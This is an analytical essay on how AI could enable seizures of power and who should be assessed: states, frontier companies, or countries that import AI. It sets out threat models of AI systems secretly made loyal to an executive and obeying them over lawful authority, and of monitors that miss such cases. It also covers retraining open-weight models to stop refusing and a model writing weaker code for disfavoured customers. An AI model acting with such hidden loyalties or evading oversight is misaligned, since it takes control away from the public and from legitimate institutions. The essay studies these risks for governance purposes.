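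Human limits are only one kind of constraint, however. Congress controls spending, judges can block orders, and voters can remove the president's party. An assessor would have to examine both what AI had replaced and whether these checks still worked, especially since V-Dem's measure of how far Congress constrains the executive has fallen.

Much of the evidence would be in contracts, budgets and military rules. An assessor could check whether a government AI system follows the president or the law when they conflict, and whether one company supplies all of the military's AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend using several suppliers and barring any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want Congress, including members of more than one party, to have access to the same AI capabilities as the head of state. These conditions could change within months.

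The president might also be the victim of a power seizure. In another of their scenarios, the US government combines all frontier AI development in a single project in 2030. The project's director secretly makes its AI systems loyal to him, and those systems then design the army's drones and robots. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the robots surround the White House. To catch this risk, a study would need to follow proposals to centralise AI development as well as presidential power. A congressional commission had already proposed such centralisation by the time the scenario appeared.

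### What a seizure would add in China

In China, a small leadership already holds power without competitive elections, so an assessor has to ask what a seizure would change. Davidson and colleagues think AI could help someone seize power in an autocracy as well as a democracy, but they analyze remedies only for democracies.

A faction might displace China's current leadership, which would be a coup in the ordinary sense. Because one unelected leadership would replace another, most Chinese people might lose less political freedom at first than people would after a coup in a democracy. The consequences could still be severe if the new leaders were more reckless or needed fewer supporters to stay in power.

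Alternatively, the existing leader might no longer need the Communist Party. Any dictator depends on supporters, and in China those supporters are within the party, which also controls the army. If the police, soldiers and administrators were AI systems loyal only to the leader, the leader could ignore the rest of the party. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI supporters might remain loyal indefinitely, which no ruler can expect of human supporters.

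This second possibility probably deserves the most attention. It would remove one of the few remaining checks on the leader, possibly without a visible coup, because the leader would already hold the top posts. Signs might include automated units that answered to the leader's personal office instead of the usual party and army bodies. Foreign researchers would find such arrangements hard to see, so they would have to be less confident in their conclusions about China than in those about the United States.

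China's leaders might also try to dominate other countries without any change of power at home. Forethought thinks China could come to produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. Analysing this threat would require evidence about China's foreign policy and industry more than about who could seize power in Beijing.

For now, China's shortage of compute makes such dominance unlikely, and its government may not be seeking it. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to build artificial general intelligence. But China's goals and its access to chips could both change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that US exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide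 more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Why two cases need studies and not scores

Scores are useful for comparing many countries, but a ranking of two countries contains almost no information. Two cases are also far too few to estimate how much weight to give each indicator. And a score could miss the most important change in China, the leader escaping the party's control, because the country is already near the bottom of V-Dem's index of liberal democracy and its score has little room to fall.

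An index would also have to count the same fact the same way in both countries, even though it can mean different things in each. Rivalry between security agencies might be a sign of disorder in the United States, where courts and elections are supposed to restrain the president, but in China it might be one of the few things that prevent a single person from controlling all the armed forces.

For each person or group able to attempt a seizure, assessors could instead study in detail whose cooperation they would need, which of those people AI could replace, who would notice, and who could still stop the attempt. If an army put its first autonomous units under a new command, the assessors could revise only that part of the study. But such studies depend on judgement, and two competent teams might disagree. Their disagreement would be easier to resolve if they answered the same questions and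 said in advance what evidence would change their minds.

### What would add a state to the list

A list of two states could soon be out of date, so it needs a rule for adding others. A reasonable rule would include any state where a group that seized power would gain control of a company close to the frontier and enough compute to keep it there. A company might count as close if its best model is no more than a year behind the leading one. China would qualify on its average gap of seven months but not on its widest gap of 14 months, so assessors should probably wait until a state has been across the cut-off for some time before adding or removing it. A country whose companies only run downloaded models would not qualify, because it could not build the next generation itself.

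Countries' shares of AI computing power could shift quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, each year's chips will make up about 60 percent of all the AI computing power sold to date. A rich country that started buying heavily could therefore gain a substantial share within a year or two, so assessors should review the list of leading states at least annually.

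Some events should prompt an immediate review, such as a frontier company moving its main research abroad, a government taking over a frontier company, or a country with little compute suddenly gaining a technical lead. The LessWrong reply to Forethought argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it got years, or perhaps only months, ahead in self-improving AI, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That seems unlikely while frontier models need so many chips, but a much cheaper training method would make it more plausible.

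## The case for assessing companies

The United States is a leading state in AI because of the companies based there. Those companies differ in who owns them, who runs them and what they do with their best models, and a single judgement about the country would hide these differences. If the people trying to seize power worked for one of the companies, as Davidson and colleagues think they might, the assessment should start with that company rather than with the country.

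### How a company could overpower a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that a company with a lead of only a few months could become a threat to the US government. The argument starts from the claim that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police had to adopt cars once criminals were driving them. Software developers already need AI to patch vulnerabilities in time, because AI finds them so quickly. Cotra expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and drones, until every country's armed forces depend on AI to defend against everyone else's.

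For now, no company has much of an advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. At ten times the speed, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace, and if research keeps accelerating, the gap will keep growing.

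Eventually, neither human institutions nor any rival's AI might be able to defend against the leading company's AI. Everyone would then have to rely on that company's systems for protection, which would give it two routes to power. It could sell its AI to the army and the police, who would have no adequate alternative. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive over the official chain of command, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could sell nothing and use its AI workforce to develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

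The step from a lead of months to overwhelming superiority is the most doubtful, and Cotra acknowledges that it depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it does the research. Rivals might also copy the leader or hire its staff. But the gap may not need to be so large. Hadshar told the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that significant gaps are likely even without a massive acceleration, partly because organisations will adopt AI at different speeds. Hadshar compares a company with much better AI to one that suddenly has 10 or 100 times as many staff while its competitors stay the same size.

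Power could also become more concentrated within the company. Hadshar worries that companies will replace their employees with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top, or that one faction will use AI to defeat the others. The eventual seizure might not be visible, because a chief executive could have secretly loyal AI systems inside a government ignore some orders and carry out others.

### Cotra's remedies

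One response would be to keep several companies at the same level, so that none could dominate. Cotra sees two problems with this. A closer race leaves each company less time to make sure it can control its own AI, so reducing the risk of a human power seizure could increase the risk of an AI takeover. It would also be hard to keep the companies precisely level. A reader, Nate Sharpe, asked whether it would be better to stop before AI can match human researchers. That would avoid the trade-off, but all the leading companies would have to hold back. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI endorse the option of a pause only if companies in several countries stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

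Cotra prefers two other measures. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them to behave differently. An independent body would have to check compliance with both.

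The first measure would prevent a company from keeping a model to itself, but it would not make buyers equal to the company. A parliament that could afford a thousand copies would still be at a disadvantage against a company running a million. The second measure addresses secret loyalties more directly, though it depends on whether inspectors can detect them.

### What an assessor could observe inside a company

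Some of the most useful evidence about power seizure exists only inside companies, such as who can use unreleased models, who can change a model's training, who controls the board, and which outsiders get early access.

Public models are a poor guide to what insiders can use. According to the Future of Life Institute, some models became so capable in 2026 that their developers would not release them without strong restrictions. Even when a developer has a good reason to hold back a model, such as safety, a few people then have access to AI that nobody outside can match, which is the situation Cotra fears.

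Companies may also begin using a model internally before outside testing is complete. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external safety tests of its model had finished only after broad internal use had begun. An assessor would want to know how many employees could use such a model before the tests finished, for what purposes, and whether anyone reviewed what they did.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much control a company can have over who uses its AI. In the first half of 2026, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for some of them. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access for defensive work. They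 could then repair important systems before attackers had comparable AI.

This was probably a sensible decision, and it makes some kinds of AI-enabled coup harder. But it also meant a private company chose who could prepare. If a future model went to a president's staff and not to the legislature, the courts or the opposition, early access could help one side in a constitutional crisis. An assessor should therefore look at who is left off the list as well as who is on it. The case also shows a problem with Cotra's first measure, which would have forced Anthropic either to sell a powerful hacking tool to anyone or to stop using it internally.

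Control over training matters most for secret loyalties. If engineers on two separate teams have to approve every change, a chief executive needs an accomplice on each team, but may not need any if AI systems make the changes on request. An assessor could check how many people have to approve a change and whether they keep a record that senior executives cannot alter.

Existing monitoring may not help much against a power seizure. OpenAI has a system that reviews the conversations and actions of its internal coding agents and alerts staff when an agent may be acting against its user's intentions or breaking company policy. That could catch a disobedient AI, but in a power seizure the AI might be doing what its user wants. The system would then help only if the request broke a policy and the people who received the alert were independent enough to act on it.

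### Who controls Anthropic

Board control is easier to study, at least at a company that wants to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
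| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their role is to help it balance profit against its public mission. The founders' 50.1 percent comes from a single Class F share, which carries no right to profits. The share lets them decide most shareholder votes, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

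On paper, this prevents the chief executive, Dario Amodei, from controlling Anthropic alone. He is one of seven founders, and the trust can replace most of the board. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. The trust is therefore a better safeguard against one rogue founder than against founders who agree with one another and have the employees' support. Public investors could do very little in either case.

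Other companies have different arrangements. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit business. xAI gave up its legal commitment to a public benefit in 2024, and SpaceX has since bought it. A score for the United States as a whole would not show these differences.

However, formal control is a limited safeguard. Trustees and directors can act only on what they know, and a chief executive who had secretly changed a model's training would be unlikely to tell them. It also matters whether anyone below the board can refuse an order. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without executive approval.

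### What company ratings cover

The institute's index is the broadest current rating of AI companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

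The index mentions power seizure in its "existential safety strategy" indicator, which includes the expectation that companies have reliable ways to prevent insiders from using superintelligent systems to seize political power. But this is a small part of the indicator, which also covers plans for controlling AI, defending against cyberattacks and dealing with mass unemployment. The experts grade each area as a whole and decide how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade for existential safety, a D+, but that grade doesn't show how well either company guards against its own executives.

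Other ratings focus on companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage severe risks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a rating by the French nonprofit SaferAI, which scored these documents from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also uses 65 criteria, adapted from high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, to rate 12 companies. Good risk management could make misuse by executives harder, especially if it includes independent oversight. But these ratings cover risk management in general, and none of the three gives a company an overall score for the risk that its executives will use its AI to gain power.

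A company's safety grade would be a poor substitute for such a score, because it does not measure how much power the company's AI could give someone. Mistral came last in the index, but a company well behind the frontier cannot give its executives exclusive access to the strongest AI, however careless it is. Anthropic came first, and the Future of Life Institute considered Anthropic's Mythos model the strongest at the time. By Cotra's reasoning, the company with the strongest AI needs the most scrutiny, even if it is also the most careful.

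Some indicators might even give better grades to companies where the risk is higher. The index favours legal structures that let a company put safety ahead of profit, for instance by limiting the influence of shareholders. A structure that could help a responsible chief executive delay a dangerous model could also help an ambitious one ignore objections. Anthropic received a B for governance, the best grade in that area, but the grade is based on evidence up to June 2026, before the company published its new share structure.

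Companies can also change the policies that earn them good grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their AI became too dangerous. An internal rule against misuse by executives would offer little protection if the same executives could rewrite it, so an assessor should check who has to approve a change.

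### The problem of secrecy

One objection is that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess them. The Future of Life Institute admits that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify companies' claims, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Employees might be the first to notice an attempted power seizure, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies.

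This is a serious problem, but assessing countries would not solve it, because a country index would not show who can change a model's training either. Outsiders could learn more if disclosure were compulsory, as it is for companies that sell shares to the public. Anthropic had to explain its voting arrangements in detail to potential investors, and governments could require similar detail about access to unreleased models. Laws in California and Illinois already protect employees who report that an AI developer is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But an employee who suspected a secret loyalty might have to argue that it met that description.

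Some facts, such as how a company protects its training systems, are too sensitive to publish. Independent inspectors could examine these confidentially and publish only their conclusions. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its competitors do not. To assess the risk of power seizure, inspectors would need to examine what senior staff can do as well as how the models behave, and the chief executive should not be able to dismiss them.

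Until inspectors have that access, an assessment should show how uncertain it is rather than simply average the available information, as CORDA did for countries.

### What a company assessment leaves out

The other main objection is that company ratings contain almost nothing about the state that a group would seize. Suppose a company's AI is secretly loyal to its chief executive. The chief executive might be able to take control if the army buys all its AI from that company, but an attempt would probably fail if the army uses four independent suppliers and requires human approval for domestic operations. An assessor who examined only the company would not know which outcome to expect.

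In one of Cotra's two routes to power, a company sells AI to the government and gains power only if officials come to depend on it, so the state's purchasing decisions are part of the risk. In the other, a company secretly develops its own weapons. This route depends less on the state's purchases, and evidence from inside the company would matter more. Even then, the result would depend partly on whether the government noticed in time and could stop the company.

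Assessing a company is least useful when the person seizing power works outside it. One reader of Cotra's essay thought that governments were more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to be overpowered by them. A president might also buy an ordinary AI system and use it against the legislature without help from anyone at the company. An assessor at the company could then find out whether the model would refuse the president's orders and whether staff would notice them, but not whether the army would cooperate.

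## The case for watching countries that import AI

In most of the world, a president who wanted to use AI against the legislature would have to get it from abroad. According to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, governments across Latin America, Africa, most of Asia and parts of Europe supply the land and electricity for data centres, while foreign firms keep the models and the chips. These countries would not appear on a list of leading AI states, and a study of frontier companies would cover them only as customers. One argument for watching them anyway is that the first AI-enabled coups will happen in the poorer ones, and that the rest of the world will learn from those coups what to expect.

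### Why developing countries might come first

The argument is that an American AI company answers to American courts, voters and journalists, so it designs its safeguards mainly with Americans in mind. In its dispute with the Pentagon, for example, Anthropic sought assurances about the mass surveillance of Americans, not of people elsewhere. A company could obey American law while a faction overseas used its model to help seize power.

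This is a gap in what companies promise, and their models may behave better than the promises require. A model that refuses to plan a coup in Washington may well refuse to plan one in Lusaka. Requests that look routine, such as moving some army units or cleaning up the electoral roll, are harder because recognizing the danger requires knowledge of local politics. An assessor could test this by sending the same requests about 50 countries, in local languages, and comparing how often the model refuses.

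Institutions in the importing country may also be less able to stop an attempt. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* lists weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and high trust in technology among the long-standing vulnerabilities that could worsen AI's effects in those countries. But poverty and weak institutions are crude guides to the risk. Roughly half of the world's countries have had a coup since 1950, and the LSE students found that rapid political and economic change predicted coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. This suggests watching for countries that buy AI for their army or police during a sharp decline.

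A foreign company or government might also help a local faction in return for minerals, access to a market or support in international votes. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, observe that the cost of running advanced models has fallen so fast that governments with little money or expertise can increasingly use them for repression. The average score on the digital repression index they use rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, although repression also increased in richer countries, including the United States and Italy.

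The most speculative part of the argument is that groups would perfect their methods in weakly protected countries and then use them at home. They might learn something from early attempts, but a method that worked against a small army and a divided court could fail against larger institutions. Other countries would still get a warning from those attempts, provided someone was watching for them.

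### Guatemala, Uganda and Zambia

People who expect foreign-backed AI coups often point to Guatemala in 1954. Two years earlier, President Jacobo Árbenz had begun to redistribute uncultivated land from large estates, and the American-owned United Fruit Company, the country's largest landowner, lobbied Washington against him. The CIA then armed and funded a few hundred exiles, who invaded under Carlos Castillo Armas, a former army officer. The exiles had little military success. But a CIA radio station broadcast reports of a large and victorious force, CIA-supplied aircraft attacked the capital, and Guatemalan officers feared that defeating the exiles would bring in American troops. The officers would not fight, and Árbenz resigned within ten days of the invasion.

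The 1954 coup in Guatemala is good evidence that a foreign power can topple a government through a small local faction. The decisive step was persuading undecided officers that they had already lost, and AI might be used for that kind of persuasion. The coup is weaker evidence about the danger from companies, because historians disagree about whether Washington acted mainly for United Fruit or out of fear of communism, and the US Justice Department sued the company under antitrust law days after Árbenz resigned. An assessor who used Guatemala as a model would worry about an AI supplier's government at least as much as about the supplier.

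The Ugandan and Zambian cases are closer to AI. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians in Uganda had helped intelligence officers read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, after the officers had failed to do so themselves. The authorities then blocked his rallies and arrested him and dozens of his supporters. The Journal also reported that Huawei employees in Zambia had helped the government find bloggers who had criticised President Edgar Lungu, and that the police had arrested the bloggers. Huawei denied the allegations, and the Journal found no evidence that executives in China had known about the work.

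If the report is right, a supplier's staff gave two governments a skill that their own security services lacked. An AI model could now provide much of that skill without a technician who might object. But both presidents already held power, and the staff only helped them harass their opponents. Lungu still lost the 2021 election and stepped down.

In a more recent case, the supplier's government was openly involved. The Insider reports that Russia shared technology with the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel to help Tehran build its own version of SORM, the system Russia's security service uses to record calls, messages and browsing. Again the beneficiary was a regime already in power. These cases are much stronger evidence that foreign technology helps rulers entrench themselves than that a supplier will install new ones, so a self-coup is probably the more likely danger in importing countries.

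### What a ruler can automate with rented AI

The argument assumes that a group can seize power without the strongest AI. Davidson and colleagues mostly consider systems that surpass top human experts, which importing countries might be the last to get. But a group only has to be stronger than the people who would try to stop it. A model that could not fool the US National Security Agency might easily fool a security service that needs a telecoms company's help to read a politician's messages.

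*The AI Autocrat*, an October 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier, examines what AI can do for an autocrat. Gunitsky (2026) summarises it in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* An autocrat needs officials, police and generals, but the most capable ones are also the best placed to overthrow him. Most autocrats have therefore preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates, and their states have governed badly. AI could give a ruler competent government without this danger, by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them.

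AI surveillance of officials already works to some extent. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was exposing, but a leader who faced less resistance might have kept it. Officials who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate are among the main obstacles to a self-coup. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) warns that autocrats will use AI to root them out unless democracies build new legal protections.

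Such a system also makes mistakes, and a ruler who wants it to miss fewer plotters has to accept more false alarms. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains that any system for predicting disloyalty needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose 20 of an army's 20,000 officers are plotting. With a low threshold, the system might flag 90 percent of the plotters and 5 percent of everyone else, which comes to 18 plotters and 999 loyal officers. Arresting them all would make the ruler many new enemies. With a high threshold, it might flag only 20 loyal officers but miss 14 of the plotters. Better AI would improve both results, but plotters are so rare that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

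States have gone less far in replacing subordinates with AI. The head of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, says that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and is pleased that they need no salary and cannot be arrested. The other examples are still only a prediction and a plan. Russia's digital development minister thinks AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years.

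All of this work is done on a screen. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, points out that "seeing is not enforcing", because someone still has to make the arrests, and that person can shirk, disobey or change sides. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that people in China, the most digitally surveilled population in the world, still protest. Surveillance may well have prevented other protests, but nobody can count them.

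Gunitsky and Schneier add that automation forces the ruler to trust a new group of people, the engineers who maintain the systems, without being able to judge their work. They could delay an alert for a few hours or hide a threat without the ruler or the ruler's aides noticing. The Russian government seems to recognise how much it needs such people. After invading Ukraine, it exempted technology workers from military service and subsidised their mortgages.

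It is unclear how long this dependence will last. Gunitsky expects AI to need human engineers for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it soon would not. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argues that even artificial general intelligence would not produce a bureaucracy without humans. But maintaining software is one of the things AI does best, so the engineers may be easier to replace than the police.

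In an importing country, many of the engineers will be foreign. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the Emirates' flagship data centre in Abu Dhabi. A ruler might see an advantage in this, because foreigners have few local allies to plot with. Gunitsky notes that Byzantine emperors employed foreign guards, and that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. But a foreign AI supplier's own government can order it to stop serving the ruler.

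For now, rented AI is most useful to someone who already commands police and soldiers. A sitting president could use it to find the officials likely to resist a self-coup and to do some of their work once they were gone. A plotter without troops would gain good advice and convincing propaganda, but would still need to win over part of the army.

### Downloadable models and the chips to run them

A ruler could avoid depending on a foreign company by downloading an open-weight model. The developer cannot cut off access or read the logs, and a competent engineer can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The drawback is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, by about four months according to Epoch AI.

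Many open-weight models are now available. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026), and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

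Downloadable models can lag much further behind the leading models in a particular skill than they do on average, as Kimi K3's cyberattack results showed. A downloaded model would therefore be a worse substitute for someone who planned to hack an army's communications than for someone who wanted to draft decrees or sort through intercepted messages.

Downloading a model is free, but running it takes chips. A trillion parameters occupy about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes. One copy therefore needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two standard servers with eight each. How many copies a group needs depends on what it wants to do:

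| Task | Rough assumptions | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a small group of plotters | One copy of the model | 16 |
| Read the messages of 10 million people | 3,000 tokens (word fragments) per person per day; each copy reads 20,000 a second | About 290 |
| Run 100,000 AI officials at once | Each copy does the work of 200 officials | 8,000 |

The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but the tasks differ by more than that. Almost any government could find 16 chips, and many could afford a few hundred. Eight thousand is about a tenth of the estimated capacity of China's Horinger campus, and probably more than most importing countries could buy and power. A government that wanted to automate its civil service would have to rent the chips, which would again make it dependent on a foreign company.

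An imported model may also carry its developer's biases in its weights. Schneier (2026) relayed tests in which the company Hirundo asked the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder to write software for different customers. The model was 19 percent more likely to produce an app that hackers could break into for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. The gaps disappeared after Hirundo altered the model. The tests do not show that the bias was deliberate, and a bias against some customers is much cruder than a secret loyalty. But a government that downloaded such a model could be importing some of its developer's politics.

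Open-weight models are available to the ruler's opponents too, so the ruler lacks the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. The government would still have an advantage because it has the phone records, the identity database and the police. But its opponents may need fewer resources. Feldstein and Joshi describe how young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to force their leaders from office.

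### How the unit depends on which AI is enough

If rented AI is enough to seize power, an assessor has to examine the supplier and the importing country together. The assessor would need to know, for example, whether the interior ministry's contract lets the supplier see how the police use its model, and whether a court in the importing country could act on what the supplier saw. The same contract might be fairly safe in a country with an independent legislature but dangerous in one where the president has just dissolved the legislature.

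An expert survey lends some support to watching countries that import AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including the centralisation of power. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable overall, but gave developers, governments and regulators the most responsibility for addressing the risks. The survey did not compare types of country. But when a country imports AI, the developer is usually abroad, so studying only one country would leave out either the people at risk or some of those who could protect them.

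If open-weight models are enough for a ruler to seize power, the supplier matters much less. It gave up most of its control when it released the weights, and the ruler could quickly switch to a competitor's model. The remaining factors are national, such as who commands the police, whether officials can safely refuse an order, and how many chips the government owns. A country index would be most useful in this case, as long as it covered AI use within the executive branch.

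If seizing power requires unreleased frontier models, importing countries matter less as places where a seizure might begin. Local factions could not get the necessary AI unless someone inside a frontier company or a leading state's government gave it to them. An assessor would learn more by studying those insiders than by assessing every country where they might help a faction.

These answers will change over time and may differ between countries. A capability that only a frontier company has today may be available to rent in a few months and to download a few months after that. Defences will also improve, but a country that is slow to patch its software or train its officers may not benefit in time. An assessor could set a few tests for each importing country, such as whether a model can break into the army's communications in a simulation, and repeat them whenever a stronger model becomes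 available to download.

### Reach and reversal

Even if the first AI-enabled coups happen in importing countries, they might not be the most important, because they would usually affect fewer people at home and abroad than a coup in a leading state. How many fewer depends on whether a leading state could dominate the world.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose each of 30 importing countries, with 40 million people apiece, has a 1 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in a given year. The expected number of people affected is

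30 × 40 million × 0.01 = 12 million.

Suppose the chance in the United States is a tenth as high. If a coup there led to control of all eight billion people, the expected number of people affected would be 8 million. If it affected only the country's own population of about 340 million, the expected number would be 340,000. Someone who doubts that one state could dominate the others should therefore care a good deal about importing countries. But this calculation leaves out how long a seizure lasts, and a worldwide regime with no outside rivals could last far longer than a national one.

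Outsiders might still reverse a seizure of power in a single country. A supplier could withdraw its AI, and neighbouring states could intervene. When Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost an election and refused to leave office, West African states sent troops across the border in January 2017, and he went into exile.

But small countries do not always recover quickly. Guatemala's civil war began six years after the 1954 coup, lasted until 1996 and killed around 200,000 people. Dictatorships have also become more durable. Democracy Digest cites a calculation by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 since. They think digital technology is part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the weaker dictatorships had already fallen by 2000.

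Outside help is least likely when an outsider backed the seizure. A supplier that had received mining rights from the new rulers would have little reason to cut them off. In 1954, the United States had the most power to restore Guatemala's President Árbenz, but it had backed the coup that removed him.

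## Who controls AI that runs across borders

A supplier can withdraw its AI from a new regime only if the regime cannot take it. Suppose a president who has just dissolved parliament runs the interior ministry on an American company's AI, hosted in a data centre outside the capital. The company can close the ministry's account from Seattle, but the president can send soldiers to seize the data centre. A country score that counts the data centre as part of the country's AI capacity doesn't show who would end up controlling the AI.

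### What each kind of control allows

The government of the country where a data centre is located can send in police, cut the electricity, arrest local staff or nationalise the site. These powers are better suited to stopping a service than to taking it over. Cloud companies manage their machines remotely and usually encrypt the disks, so a government that seized the building would not get a working system if the company withheld the keys.

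Anyone who seized a foreign company's data centre would get its chips. Unless the company disabled the machines first, competent engineers could wipe them and install an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Few importing countries could buy enough chips to automate a civil service, but a foreign company might already have installed that many there. Seizing a data centre will therefore become more tempting as open-weight models improve.

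The company that operates the machines can act faster than the host government. It can suspend a customer's account or slow the service down, and it can see how much computing the customer uses. It may also be able to read the customer's data, depending on who holds the encryption keys. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) uses an accidental outage to illustrate what a deliberate cut-off could do. In December 2021, a brief failure at one Amazon data centre in Virginia froze banking apps, warehouses and home security cameras across the eastern United States. A cut-off could cause similar disruption for a police force that relied on one provider.

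The operator must in turn obey its own government, which can demand data or forbid the company to deal with certain people. The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider subject to US law to hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant or similar order, even if the data are abroad. The provider can ask a court to cancel the order in limited cases, mainly when the customer is foreign and disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States.

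The act means that storing data at home offers less protection than many governments had assumed, though it does not let American officials browse foreign servers at will or switch them off. According to the newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft France admitted under oath to the French Senate in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from the American authorities. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law is thought to have similar effects.

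Chip suppliers, and the governments that license their exports, mainly control how much new compute a country can get. Revoking a licence does not stop chips that are already running, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. But at the current growth in chip sales, a country's share of the world's AI compute would fall by about 60 percent if it received no new chips for a year. This decline would be too slow to stop a coup, although it could weaken the regime that followed. Export rules also restrict where chips go more than who uses them. According to Epoch AI, as of April 2026 the rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent compute outside China.

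The developer that holds a model's weights decides what the model does. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, replace it with a weaker version or withdraw it. A ministry might not notice a small loss of quality, so a developer could hamper a regime without openly breaking with it. A developer could also use a routine update to add a secret loyalty to the model every customer uses.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. A cloud company in a dispute with a developer could therefore disrupt every government that uses that developer's models.

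### Where AI compute is and who owns it

Few countries have more than one or two of these kinds of control. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide "compute sovereignty" into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They examined nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 percent of the global market. They used the providers' websites and customer menus to list every cloud region (a group of data centres in one area from which a provider rents out compute) and check which AI chips each region offered.

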